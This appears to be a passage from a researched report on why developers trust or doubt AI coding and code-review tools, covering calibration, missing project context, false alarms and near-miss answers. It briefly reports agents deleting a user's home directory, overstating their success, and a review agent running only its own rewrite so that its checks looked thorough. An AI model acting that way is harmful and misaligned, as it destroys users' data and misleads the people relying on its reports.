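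Trust also depends on beliefs other than an estimate of the model's reliability. A developer who is now almost certain that the model gets 15% of answers wrong may have a better reason to check its work than when she was unsure.

The example assumes that the developers find out which answers were wrong. If each notices only 15 of the 30 errors, they each count 185 right answers, and their estimates end up at about 93% and 89%. Both would then trust the model too much, and further use would not correct this as long as they kept missing half of the errors.

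Some kinds of use provide almost no feedback about a model's reliability. Developers learn something about it when their code fails a test, but there is no such test for a comforting reply. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who frequently turned to AI for emotional support. Their trust grew partly because the system felt familiar as it personalised its replies. Its consistently positive and persuasive language also seemed to encourage trust and to make it harder for them to remember that they were talking to a machine.

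### What happens when people see a mistake

The example also gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which people may not do. *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, describes a set of forecasting experiments. Participants predicted, for instance, how well business students had done in their studies, and chose whether to tie their bonus to a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and had therefore seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made similar mistakes.

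If the optimist and the sceptic both count every error three times, their 200 answers count as 170 right and 90 wrong. The optimist's estimate is then about 68% and the sceptic's about 64%, far below the true 85%. More use would make them more certain of an estimate that is too low.

Later experiments narrowed the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Developers can similarly edit generated code before they use it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So people do not necessarily start out averse to algorithms, and the reaction that Dietvorst and his colleagues found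 may depend on seeing one fail. All of these experiments concerned numerical estimates and forecasts, so their results may not fully apply to a language model that writes code or text.

Shah and colleagues' students come closer to that situation, and errors did not always lower their trust in Copilot. Among those whose trust fell during the lecture, 75% mentioned incorrect code as a reason, but 26% of those whose trust rose also mentioned it. The instructor had pointed out the mistakes during the demonstration, and some students may have trusted Copilot more once they knew where it goes wrong. During the project, 54% of the students who lost trust said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work, and so did 29% of those who gained trust. Whether an experience like this raises or lowers trust can depend on what the person expected.

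### New models and different tasks slow the learning

The two developers' experience applies to one version of one model. When the vendor replaces that version, they have to decide how much of what they learned still applies. The Stack Overflow essay about tools compares this to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to relearn how to use it each time.

Suppose the new version is right 95% of the time. The sceptic tries it on 40 questions and gets 38 right answers. If he treats it as the same model, he adds these to his old count and estimates its accuracy at 218/260, or about 84%. If he discards his old experience and starts again from Beta(10, 10), his estimate is 48/60, or 80%, and he is much less certain than before. Both estimates are too low. If the new version had become worse at something he relies on, his old experience would have made him trust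 it too much.

Opinions seem to shift when models change. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Trust was slightly more common than distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Personal experience was the most common reason people gave for their attitude. However, different people post at different times, so these shifts do not show how any one person's trust changed.

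Research on trust goes out of date as the tools change. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) describes interviews with 17 developers who had spent a week collecting moments when an AI tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them. They said they built trust through trial and error, and that their first expectations affected it. Shah and colleagues point out that this research did not cover the version of Copilot with a chat window, which programmers now use extensively to generate code. Learning in 2023 how far to trust a few suggested lines taught developers little about how far to trust a coding agent that writes a whole pull request.

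Even when the model stays the same, users learn how far to trust it more slowly because its reliability varies by task. One engineer in Butler and colleagues' trial wrote that AI "gets more wrong than right" on configuration files, while another was "SHOCKED at how well it wrote docs". Experience with either of these tasks is a poor guide to the other.

Suppose the optimist and the sceptic spread their 200 answers evenly over ten kinds of task and judge each kind separately. Each kind then has only 20 answers, of which 17 are right. The optimist's estimate for each kind is 36/40, or 90%, and the sceptic's is 27/40, or about 68%, so they still disagree by more than 22 points after the same 200 answers. They could learn faster by applying what they see on one kind of task to all the others, but if the model summarises well and invents references, they would then trust its summaries too little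 and its references too much.

People seem to trust language models partly task by task and partly as a whole. Bouyzourn and Birch's students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and citing sources. Yet their trust in its references was the strongest correlate of their overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A simpler explanation is that students who trust ChatGPT in general rate it higher for everything, including citing sources, which most others doubt it can do well.

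### Senior developers are a separate case

According to Stack Overflow's article on domain expertise, experienced developers typically show the most distrust. Experience here means years in the profession, so this is not evidence that familiarity with AI lowers trust.

Senior developers use AI a little less often. In a February 2026 Stack Overflow survey of almost 900 people, 56% of experienced developers used it at work every day, compared with 59% of mid-career and 68% of early-career developers. Since less frequent users trust AI less, this could explain a little of senior developers' distrust. Daily users were 19 percentage points more likely to trust AI than weekly users in 2025, and about 30 points more likely than everyone who did not use it daily. Multiplying each of these differences by the 12-point difference in daily use between the most and least experienced groups gives a difference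 in trust of only two to four points. If senior developers trust AI much less than that, there must be another reason, such as being better at spotting faults or being responsible for riskier work.

Rahman and colleagues found that neither years of software development nor years of code review significantly predicted how much less a reviewer trusted AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. This can be consistent with Stack Overflow's result, because strict senior reviewers may give low ratings to both kinds of code, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

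Expertise can also make people too dismissive of algorithms. In experiments by Logg and her colleagues, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. No comparable result shows whether senior developers lose anything by distrusting language models. A first step would be to compare senior and junior developers who use AI equally often, which should be possible with the individual answers to Stack Overflow's surveys.

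## Why does missing knowledge of a codebase cause doubt?

Developers who have worked on a project for years know things about it that may never be given to a language model, such as why an odd-looking function has to stay as it is. A suggestion that suits most projects can therefore be wrong for theirs. Newer tools search or read the project before answering, which supplies some of that knowledge, but users often can't tell how much.

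### What the model has in front of it

A language model's training covers programming languages, popular libraries and common ways of solving problems, but usually not a company's private code. Anything specific to a private project has to come from the context, the text that the tool gives the model with each request. The context typically consists of the user's question, the earlier conversation, some standing instructions and part of the project's code.

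A model may get only a very small part of the codebase. Code review tools often start from a diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. According to *LAURA* (2025), a diff by default includes only three unchanged lines on either side of each change. If a developer edits line 200 of a file, the model gets lines 197 to 203 and may miss a check on line 150 that makes the edit safe.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reviewer needs to see more than the diff. Experienced engineers verified 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much code someone would have to see to make each one. The diff was enough for 50% of the comments, while 34% required the rest of the file and 15% required other files or background on the pull request. Language models wrote about three quarters of the comments, so the collection may leave out faults that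 only someone who knows the project would notice.

Some of the missing knowledge is not in any file. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of another 80. Interviewees said that the reasons for design decisions, old constraints and project conventions often exist only in developers' heads. One said they have to ask a colleague why the code looks the way it does, but "the model has no way to ask". The reason for a change may be in a ticket (a written request for a feature or repair) that the tool cannot open. The code may also depend on a linked service (a separate program) that another team maintains in its own repository.

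### Code that runs and is still wrong for the project

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to write a function that sets up a question-answering system. The system searches a collection of texts for useful passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers gave the agent all the code that the function depended on and a summary of what an agent had learned about that code. The function ran without an error and closely followed the patterns in the existing code, but it failed every test because it broke two rules that nobody had written down.

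The first rule concerned the search, which converts each question and passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Another part of the code puts every question into a fixed template before converting it, so the passages need the same template. The agent converted the passages without it. That would be correct in a project with no template, but here it makes the search less accurate without producing an error message.

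The second rule concerned how the system calls the language model. The agent passed the necessary function directly to the system, which was enough for the system itself. But other parts of the project look up that function in a shared registry, and the agent had not added it there. Those parts would therefore switch to a default model, again without an error message.

A developer might merge this code after trying it once and getting a reasonable answer. To find the faults, she would have to know the two rules or have tests that cover them. She would have found no warning in the agent's log, because the agent never looked for the rules.

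Jiang and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and write that it exists only in developers' minds. That is too strong for their own example, because other parts of the code use the template and the registry. A careful reader of those parts could work out both rules, even though no file contains an instruction to follow them in new functions.

Other rules do not appear in the code. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the request, match the local style and pass the tests, but violate a business rule that nobody has added to the repository. Suppose an online shop has promised its bank that a person will approve every refund above €5,000. If the shop has never had such a refund, the promise might not appear anywhere in its code, and an agent that automates refunds will break it.

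### Searching the project before answering

Many tools try to fill these gaps with retrieval-augmented generation, searching for relevant text and giving it to the model before it answers. The tool first builds an index by splitting the project's files into chunks, such as single functions, and converting each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers.

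When a developer asks "How do we refund an order?", the tool converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the chunks with the closest numbers. Some tools match keywords instead. The tool then copies the best few chunks into the prompt, and the model uses that prompt to answer.

Each step can go wrong. The index may be older than the code, or a chunk may end just before the comment that explains its code. The search can also return text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests this step, therefore counts a file as relevant if the agent needs to read it next, whether or not it is the file most similar to the question. In the refund example, the search may find the refund function and its tests but miss the rounding rule, because that rule is in a file about currencies that never mentions refunds.

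Extra code can also mislead the model. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) reports a test of CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, on completing unfinished code. The model got 290 completions right when given only the current file, and 374 when also given code from other files. However, 143 of the original 290 became wrong with the extra code, so 227 others must have become right. A user of that tool would have been better off on average, but would also have seen it fail on requests it could handle without the extra code.

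Zhang and colleagues tested newer models as code reviewers, with and without three chunks of code from a keyword search. The extra code appears to have made almost no difference. Once an apparent labelling mistake is corrected, precision (the share of a model's comments that were correct) changed by less than one percentage point for every model. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra code cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision from 8.7% to 5.8%, and conclude that such a search can do serious harm, but their overall results list the keyword-search figures for all five models under the wrong names. For example, their breakdown by type of comment implies that Claude found 43.6% of the known faults after the keyword search, but the overall results list that figure under GPT-5.2.

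Added context helped a little more in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026). The best combination, which added neighbouring code and similar past changes, raised the main score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue it found and by 1.16 points when it reported only the most important one.

### Agents that explore the repository

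A coding agent can search many times, using each result to decide where to look next. It might search for "refund", open the file it finds, notice that the code there calls a function from the currency file, and open that file too. The agent can then reach the rounding rule that a single search missed.

*ContextBench* (2026) compares the code that agents gather with the code that expert developers considered necessary for the same repair. Of the four models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired the most problems, 53%. On average, it gathered 59% of the necessary lines, and only 37% of the lines it gathered were necessary. Agents also opened relevant code and then failed to use it in the repair. The researchers chose difficult problems, and newer models probably do better, but in these tests, access to a whole repository did not ensure that agents had the right parts of it in context.

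Agents can also miss problems that are easy to see. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made far fewer comments when it worked as an agent, and its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%. But the share of known faults it found dropped from 43% to between 10% and 14% (the paper's results are inconsistent). The other four models gained much less precision and also found far fewer faults. All five ran in Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic builds for its own models, which may have put the other four at a disadvantage.

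The agent also has to decide when it has read enough. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), current coding agents tend to start work before they have read the code that their change depends on. But reading more fills the context with material that can distract the model or push out earlier instructions. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of space, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

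### Writing the rules down for the agent

Teams can also state their conventions in an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. The file often describes the project's layout, how to run its tests and which style to follow. If the team in the first example had written "register every model function in the shared registry" in this file, the agent would have had the rule without searching for it.

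So far these files have done little to help agents pass tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the average success rate by 2.4%, and files written by language models lowered it by 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files increased the cost of a task by 23% on average, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

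The agents followed the instructions. They used a tool called uv, which installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The instructions also led them to run more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But the overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The 288 runs covered 17 tasks for Codex and 15 of those tasks for Claude Code.

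| What the agent received | Claude Code: runs that passed | Codex: runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full file in its instructions | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes on the project to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri looked at runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classifies this as a poor design choice. Missing context could equally explain it, because a developer who knew why the team wanted the change might have chosen correctly. The study is also too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that, with 17 tasks, it would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

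Both studies also gave the agents more information than a busy developer usually would. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model turn the original requests into detailed specifications. Khatri used the descriptions of finished pull requests, written by people who already knew the solution. An instruction file adds less when the request already contains much of the information the agent needs.

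Tests are also a poor measure of whether code follows a project's conventions. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, whose style guide omits the brackets around a single parameter in a certain kind of short function. Code with the brackets works just as well, so it would pass ordinary tests, but a reviewer might still reject it. Agents sometimes break even written rules like this one because they copy nearby code that breaks them. *ContextCov* therefore turns written instructions into automatic checks.

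Missing knowledge seems to matter more in specialised software. Jiang and colleagues' agent succeeded only 19.1% of the time on a set of such tasks. Giving it all the code that each solution depended on raised the rate by a fifth, to about 23%, and summaries of that code added very little. They then removed the contents of existing functions and had the agent rewrite them as practice. A program compared each attempt with the original, and the agent recorded its mistakes. Agents with these notes solved 16.7% more tasks than agents using the best alternative method, so practice can teach an agent some of what it doesn't learn from reading the code.

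Instruction files also need upkeep, because agents usually follow them and an outdated rule could do more harm than no rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining these files as carefully as a program's settings, and mentions a guide to a library of agent skills that gave three inconsistent counts.

### What ten reviewers at WirelessCar found

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) examines context and trust together at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars. The study began with interviews about code review, in which seven employees from four teams complained about long waits, very large pull requests and interruptions to their other work. They also said that reviewers sometimes lacked context, because a pull request did not explain why its author had made the change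 or what effect it should have. Missing knowledge is therefore a problem for human reviewers too, though they can ask the author.

Some teams were not allowed to use AI tools. Interviewees who used them liked them for writing code, but nobody had made them a formal part of code review. Several people hoped a model could summarise large changes or check them against the requirements, while some worried about security and false alarms.

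The researchers then built an assistant with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025. It used retrieval-augmented generation, with separate tools for searching the pull request, the full source code and the ticket that had prompted the change. Ten employees, five of whom had taken part in the interviews, each reviewed two real pull requests of similar size. Four of the employees belonged to the team that owned the code, and the rest came from other teams.

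Each person worked on two pull requests with the assistant. For one, it wrote a summary and a list of possible problems before the person began, and for the other, it only answered questions. In the first mode, the researchers put the whole pull request into the prompt because a search might have returned only part of it. They varied which pull request went with which mode from person to person, watched the sessions and interviewed each person afterwards.

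Several participants found the assistant generally accurate, and some said that it confirmed their own thoughts or pointed out something they would have missed. One especially liked that it could read the ticket, because they always began a review by opening it. But the assistant made mistakes, such as wrongly reporting that an import (a line that makes code from another file available) was missing. The study does not explain this mistake, but a model that is given only the lines around a change can easily make it, because imports are usually at the top of the file.

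One participant feared that the assistant's list would draw attention away from other problems, and another described how a wrong suggestion could waste hours. Others saw little risk as long as they could choose not to use the assistant. Participants traced many of its limits to missing context, including documents about the system's architecture and the company's internal conventions. The assistant also depended on the quality of the documentation and descriptions people had written, so it could not explain a change if the author had left out the reason.

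Most participants preferred to have the assistant review the code first, especially for large, unfamiliar or low-risk changes. Some preferred to lead the review themselves when they knew the code well or when a mistake could be serious. People who don't know a codebase gain the most from the assistant's summary, but they are the least able to notice when the assistant has overlooked a local rule.

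The study had only ten volunteers, all from one company, so it cannot be used to estimate how common these views are. Some comments were about imagined situations, such as joining a new team, and the researchers recorded how accurate the assistant seemed but did not measure its actual accuracy. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same material, but it would still lack the architecture documents if nobody gave it access to them.

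### What people say they need before they trust an answer

Missing context was also a leading concern in a small study of model-based development, in which people describe a system with diagrams before or alongside its code. Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael (2026), in *The Case for Vibe Modeling*, asked 17 software engineering students about four imagined projects. In one, an AI system wrote code and then drew a diagram to explain it. Eleven students chose "lacks knowledge about the specific context" as a reason for distrusting the result, making it the most common reason. Five students chose it in each of two other projects, where the AI drew or updated the diagrams before it produced code.

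Lack of context was not among the five most common reasons in the fourth scenario, where the AI drew a diagram of an old codebase. We might expect the concern to be greatest there, because old projects have the most history. The students may have assumed that the AI could get what it needed from the code, or the difference may be due to chance, because the group was so small.

Professional developers also seem to value knowledge that the code does not contain. In its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 85% considered project goals and requirements a source of trusted context, compared with 73% for code and documentation. For answers to specific questions, 72% turned to coworkers, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation. Of those who develop with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew, where they can supply the missing knowledge themselves and notice when an answer ignores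 it.

These results fit the idea that missing context causes doubt, but they don't prove it. None of these studies compared the trust of people given a well-informed model with that of people given a poorly informed one. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a product that supplies companies' internal knowledge to AI systems.

### Why the doubt remains when the agent can read everything

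Agents that can open any file in a repository have removed part of the problem, since they can find the currency file without a developer pasting it in. But the projects in Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark averaged 3,337 files, and the largest had more than 26,000. An agent usually searches the repository and opens a small fraction of the files. It also cannot read a conversation between two developers, or open another team's service if it has no access to it.

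An answer based on the right files can look the same as one that is not, so users may not know which answers to doubt. Suppose an agent answers 100 requests that each depend on a project convention. It finds the convention for 80 of them and gets 4 wrong. It misses the convention for the other 20 and gets 10 wrong. A developer who could see which 20 answers lacked the convention could catch 10 of the 14 errors by checking only those. If all the answers look alike, checking 20 at random would catch about three, and she would have good reason to doubt each answer, even though 86 are right.

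Showing where an answer came from could help her choose what to check. Stack Overflow reports that 93% of respondents needed AI to name its sources before they would trust its output. Many coding agents already list the files they open. A developer who knows that the currency file matters can see from the list that the agent never opened it. The list is less useful to a newcomer, who doesn't know which files to expect. It also doesn't show whether the agent used what it read, and it can't include a rule that nobody wrote down.

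An agent's report of success is also weak evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software features in stages and tested their own work, while the researchers kept a second set of tests hidden. The agents included one based on Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model. When the agents' final tests passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. The rate was 24.5% when the previous stage had already failed the hidden tests. The agents' tests missed requirements in the specification, so they are even less likely to catch violations of rules the specification leaves out.

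Some teams tell their agents to stop and ask a person when they lack information. About 84% of respondents in Lyu and colleagues' survey rated this practice effective. It works only when the agent detects that information is missing. Jiang and colleagues' agent broke two rules and did not detect that it lacked information about either one.

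## Why can feedback be rated good and still not be relied on?

A developer can often tell whether a review comment is right by looking at the line it refers to. To accept the next comment without checking it, she would have to know how often comments from the same source are right, and whether anything would alert her to the wrong ones. A tool can write many comments that she finds excellent and still be wrong too often for her to stop checking.

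A review with more comments is also more likely to contain an error. If each comment has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all eight comments in a review will be right only 43% of the time. The reader might praise seven of them but still have to read all eight to find the wrong one.

### Better feedback came with more false alarms

A false alarm is a warning about a fault that is not there. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) measured how often language models raise them. The study repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, who found that models reject far more correct programs when they also have to explain and fix the code.

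Six models, most of them smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed 424 correct and 612 faulty short programs in Python and Java. Each program came with a written requirement, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether the program met it. Farrag counts a "no" on a correct program as a false rejection and a "yes" on a faulty program as a false acceptance. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that a model rejected, not the share of its rejections that were wrong.

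When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. That rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. False acceptance hardly changed, at 1.0% for a verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and a fix. Farrag points to research showing that AI assistants tend to go along with the premise of a request. A model that has to propose a fix may be more likely to treat the program as broken.

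When the models were right, their feedback was very good. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It worked through the case of 35 and 21, showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same two numbers, and proposed a fix that returned the right answer, 7. Farrag used other language models to judge the explanations, and they rated 99.5% of those for faulty programs as identifying the actual fault. The proposed fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

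The prompt that produced the most useful feedback also produced the least reliable warnings. The false warnings also came with explanations and fixes. Of 406 fixes that the models proposed for correct programs, 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run, so a developer who applied every fix without reading it would sometimes break working code.

### How a reviewer can be right 85.5% of the time and most of its warnings false

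Suppose a team sends 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, to a reviewer with these error rates, rounded to 16% for sound changes and 1% for faulty ones. The reviewer flags 99 of the faulty changes and misses one. It also flags 144 of the 900 sound changes and passes the other 756. It is right about 855 changes, or 85.5%, but 144 of its 243 warnings (59%) are false, which gives it a precision of 41%.

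The result depends heavily on how many changes are faulty. If *p* is that share, the share of warnings that are false is:

0.16 × (1 − *p*) / (0.16 × (1 − *p*) + 0.99 × *p*)

| Faulty changes in 1,000 | Verdicts that are right | Warnings | Warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 168 | 94% |
| 50 | 84.8% | 202 | 75% |
| 100 | 85.5% | 243 | 59% |
| 300 | 88.5% | 409 | 27% |
| 500 | 91.5% | 575 | 14% |

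In this table, the share of verdicts that are right varies by about seven percentage points, while the share of warnings that are false varies by 80. In Farrag's experiment, where 59% of the programs were faulty, only about one warning in ten was false. A team could adopt a reviewer because of a test like that and then find that most of its warnings are wrong, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed. A careful team would get the highest share of false warnings, because its developers catch more of their own faults before anyone reviews the code.

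The reviewer's approvals are far more reliable than its warnings. In the example with 100 faulty changes, it passed 757 changes, only one of which was faulty. At that rate, a developer could skip checking the changes it passes. But real projects are harder, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed more than half of the known faults in the real pull requests that Zhang and colleagues used.

False warnings take time to check. Suppose each warning takes ten minutes. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the team spends about 25 minutes for each real fault it finds. If only ten are faulty, it has to check 17 warnings per fault, which takes nearly three hours. In that second case, ignoring the warnings saves time if a typical fault takes an hour to repair later, unless the code handles something like payments, where one missed fault can do far more harm than an hour's lost work.

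Developers see only the warnings, not these percentages. With ten faulty changes in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that the first ten warnings are all false. A developer who has dismissed ten in a row may well stop reading them, which is the kind of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley attributed to false alarms. She then misses the real warnings and stops learning how reliable the tool is, so she may not notice if a new version is much better.

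A new version may well be better. When Jin and Chen's models had to explain and fix the code, they rejected 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, while Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% under the same original scoring. The models also differ widely. With the same prompt, GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4% of the correct programs in the checked set, and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8%. If it missed as few faults as the other models, about 26% of its warnings would be false in a team where 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty.

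### Some of the false alarms were real faults

Farrag also found that many of the programs labelled correct were wrong. Some came from a well-known collection of programming problems, and the test files released with Jin and Chen's study defined the checks for those problems but never ran them. Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests before calculating the 16.0%. A later search, mostly among programs the models had rejected, found another 79 that gave wrong results on valid inputs.

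With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also explained and fixed the code. If 100 of a team's 1,000 changes were faulty and the models caught all of them, the higher rate would make 34.7% of the warnings false. That share may be slightly too low, because the search for wrong labels covered accepted programs less thoroughly.

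Many of the newly found faults appear only with extreme inputs, such as a number too large for the program to store. A developer who knows her shop will never sell two billion of any item may reasonably call a warning about such a number a false alarm. If such faults don't count, the false-rejection rate is 8.7%, and about 44% of the same team's warnings are false. The share of false warnings is therefore 35%, 44% or 59%, depending on what counts as a fault. A developer's dismissal is also weak evidence that a warning was wrong, because the benchmark's own tests had missed some of these faults.

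### How often developers act on automated comments

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared 4,486 comments on code from four automated review tools with 1,166 comments from people on the same 51 software projects on GitHub. They used two language models to judge whether later changes to the file had dealt with each comment. Depending on the tool, 0.9% to 19.2% of the automated comments led to a change, compared with 60% of the human ones.

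Much of the automated feedback gave developers little to act on. About 40% of the most popular tool's comments made no specific suggestion and only summarized the code or gave general advice, such as testing thoroughly. Tools that commented on particular lines did better (6.5% and 19.2%) than tools that commented on a whole file (0.9% and 4.2%). The tools were also early, and many relied on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

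The figures are much higher for newer tools. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments that three coding agents had left on 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. (The title comes from a developer's reply to one of the others.)

Sun and colleagues looked for changes in the code, while Cynthia and colleagues counted clicks on a button, so their figures of 19% and 73% don't show a rise. A developer may click "resolve" because she has fixed the problem or because she disagrees and wants the comment out of the way. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that closing a comment doesn't prove that anyone repaired the code. In Alenezi's example, a reviewer points out that a function accepts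 an order quantity of −3, although only positive numbers are valid. The developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers, so the comment looks settled, but the function still accepts zero. The same caution applies to a report Alenezi cites from the appliance maker Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved.

The count also misses some comments that developers acted on. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments, and in 114 the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. In another 112, the developer replied that the code was deliberately written that way, often because of something specific to the project that the agent had no access to. In 67, the developer said the comment was wrong. The most active contributors to a project took part in 60% of the sampled discussions but wrote 72% of the replies saying the code was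 deliberate, perhaps because they know the reasons for it.

Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. Some developers probably fixed the problem without replying, and others may never have read the comment. The records do not show which happened, so resolution rates are a poor measure of both precision and trust.

### Answers that are "almost right"

The best-known complaint about AI-generated code is that it is nearly correct. In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked developers which problems they had with AI tools. Answers that come close but are still wrong were a problem for 66%, and 45.2% selected the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. Waters and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* both report the figures this way. Stack Overflow's own blog post reverses them, giving 45% for almost-right answers and 66% for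 extra time spent fixing them. The blog post is probably mistaken, because Stack Overflow's (2025) press release also gives 45% for debugging.

The 66% is the share of developers who have this problem, not the share of answers that have it. A developer who gets one near miss a month could tick the same box as one who gets five a day. The respondents also include the 23.5% who, according to the chart in The Decoder, said they did not use AI regularly. If none of them ticked "almost right", about 86% of the others did.

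An almost-right answer is harder to catch than a plainly wrong one. When code crashes, the person running it sees the problem within seconds. A currency function that wrongly rounds yen to two decimal places can run, pass the tests and look like the work of a competent programmer. The technology news site TechSpot notes that such near misses can hide faults that take hours to fix, especially when junior developers accept suggestions too readily.

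Two tools can make the same number of mistakes and deserve different treatment. Suppose each gives 70 right answers out of 100. The first tool's 30 wrong answers all crash immediately, so a developer can throw them away and use the rest without reading them closely. The second tool has 5 answers that crash and 25 that are almost right, so she has to examine 95 answers, 70 of them right, to find those 25. If asked to rate the answers one by one, she might still give the second tool higher marks, because an almost-right answer is better than a useless one.

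### The same confident tone throughout

She could skip much of this work if the text showed where it was weak. A colleague who is unsure might write "I haven't checked this part", which tells the reader where to look. A language model can write that too, but Kalai and colleagues showed that training for tests that reward guessing can make it less likely to do so. A paragraph based on a guess can then sound as sure as one based on good evidence.

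Data from Cynthia and colleagues suggest that how well a comment is written is a weak guide to whether developers will act on it. They had a language model rate each comment from 1 to 10. Median scores for clarity and relevance were the same whether or not developers acted on the comments, while the median for conciseness was 7 for those they acted on and 6 for the rest. The clearest difference was that developers acted on 75.5% of comments with ready-made code and 64.6% of those without it, perhaps because GitHub lets them apply such code directly.

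Cynthia and colleagues then combined these features with each comment's length and the kind of explanation it gave to predict which comments developers would act on. Their model had an AUC of 0.58, which means that, given one comment developers acted on and one they didn't, it rated the first as more likely to be acted on 58% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Developers ignore some correct comments and act on some bad ones, so this is only an indirect test of whether style reveals errors. But the result doesn't support the idea that readers can tell which comments are worth acting on by how well they are written.

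Asking a model the same question twice can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Farrag had second answers for 167 cases in which a model had wrongly rejected a program labelled correct. In 28 (17%), the model accepted the program the second time. Across all 3,341 requests that the models happened to answer twice, the verdict changed only 2.6% of the time. The wrong rejections were much less stable than the average verdict, but a developer who saw only one answer couldn't have known this, because the answer was a plain "no".

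Asking twice would not help much, however, because the model would repeat most of its mistakes. In the earlier example, the reviewer raised 144 false warnings and 99 real ones. If a second request removed 17% of the false warnings and none of the real ones, about 120 false warnings would remain, and their share of all warnings would fall only from 59% to 55%.

Signs of careful work can mislead too. Farrag also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the Python programs and let it run code. It caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the new version works, but not that the original was broken. A developer who saw in the log that the agent had run code might trust its verdict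 more than they should.

### Full explanations raised trust but not clearly agreement

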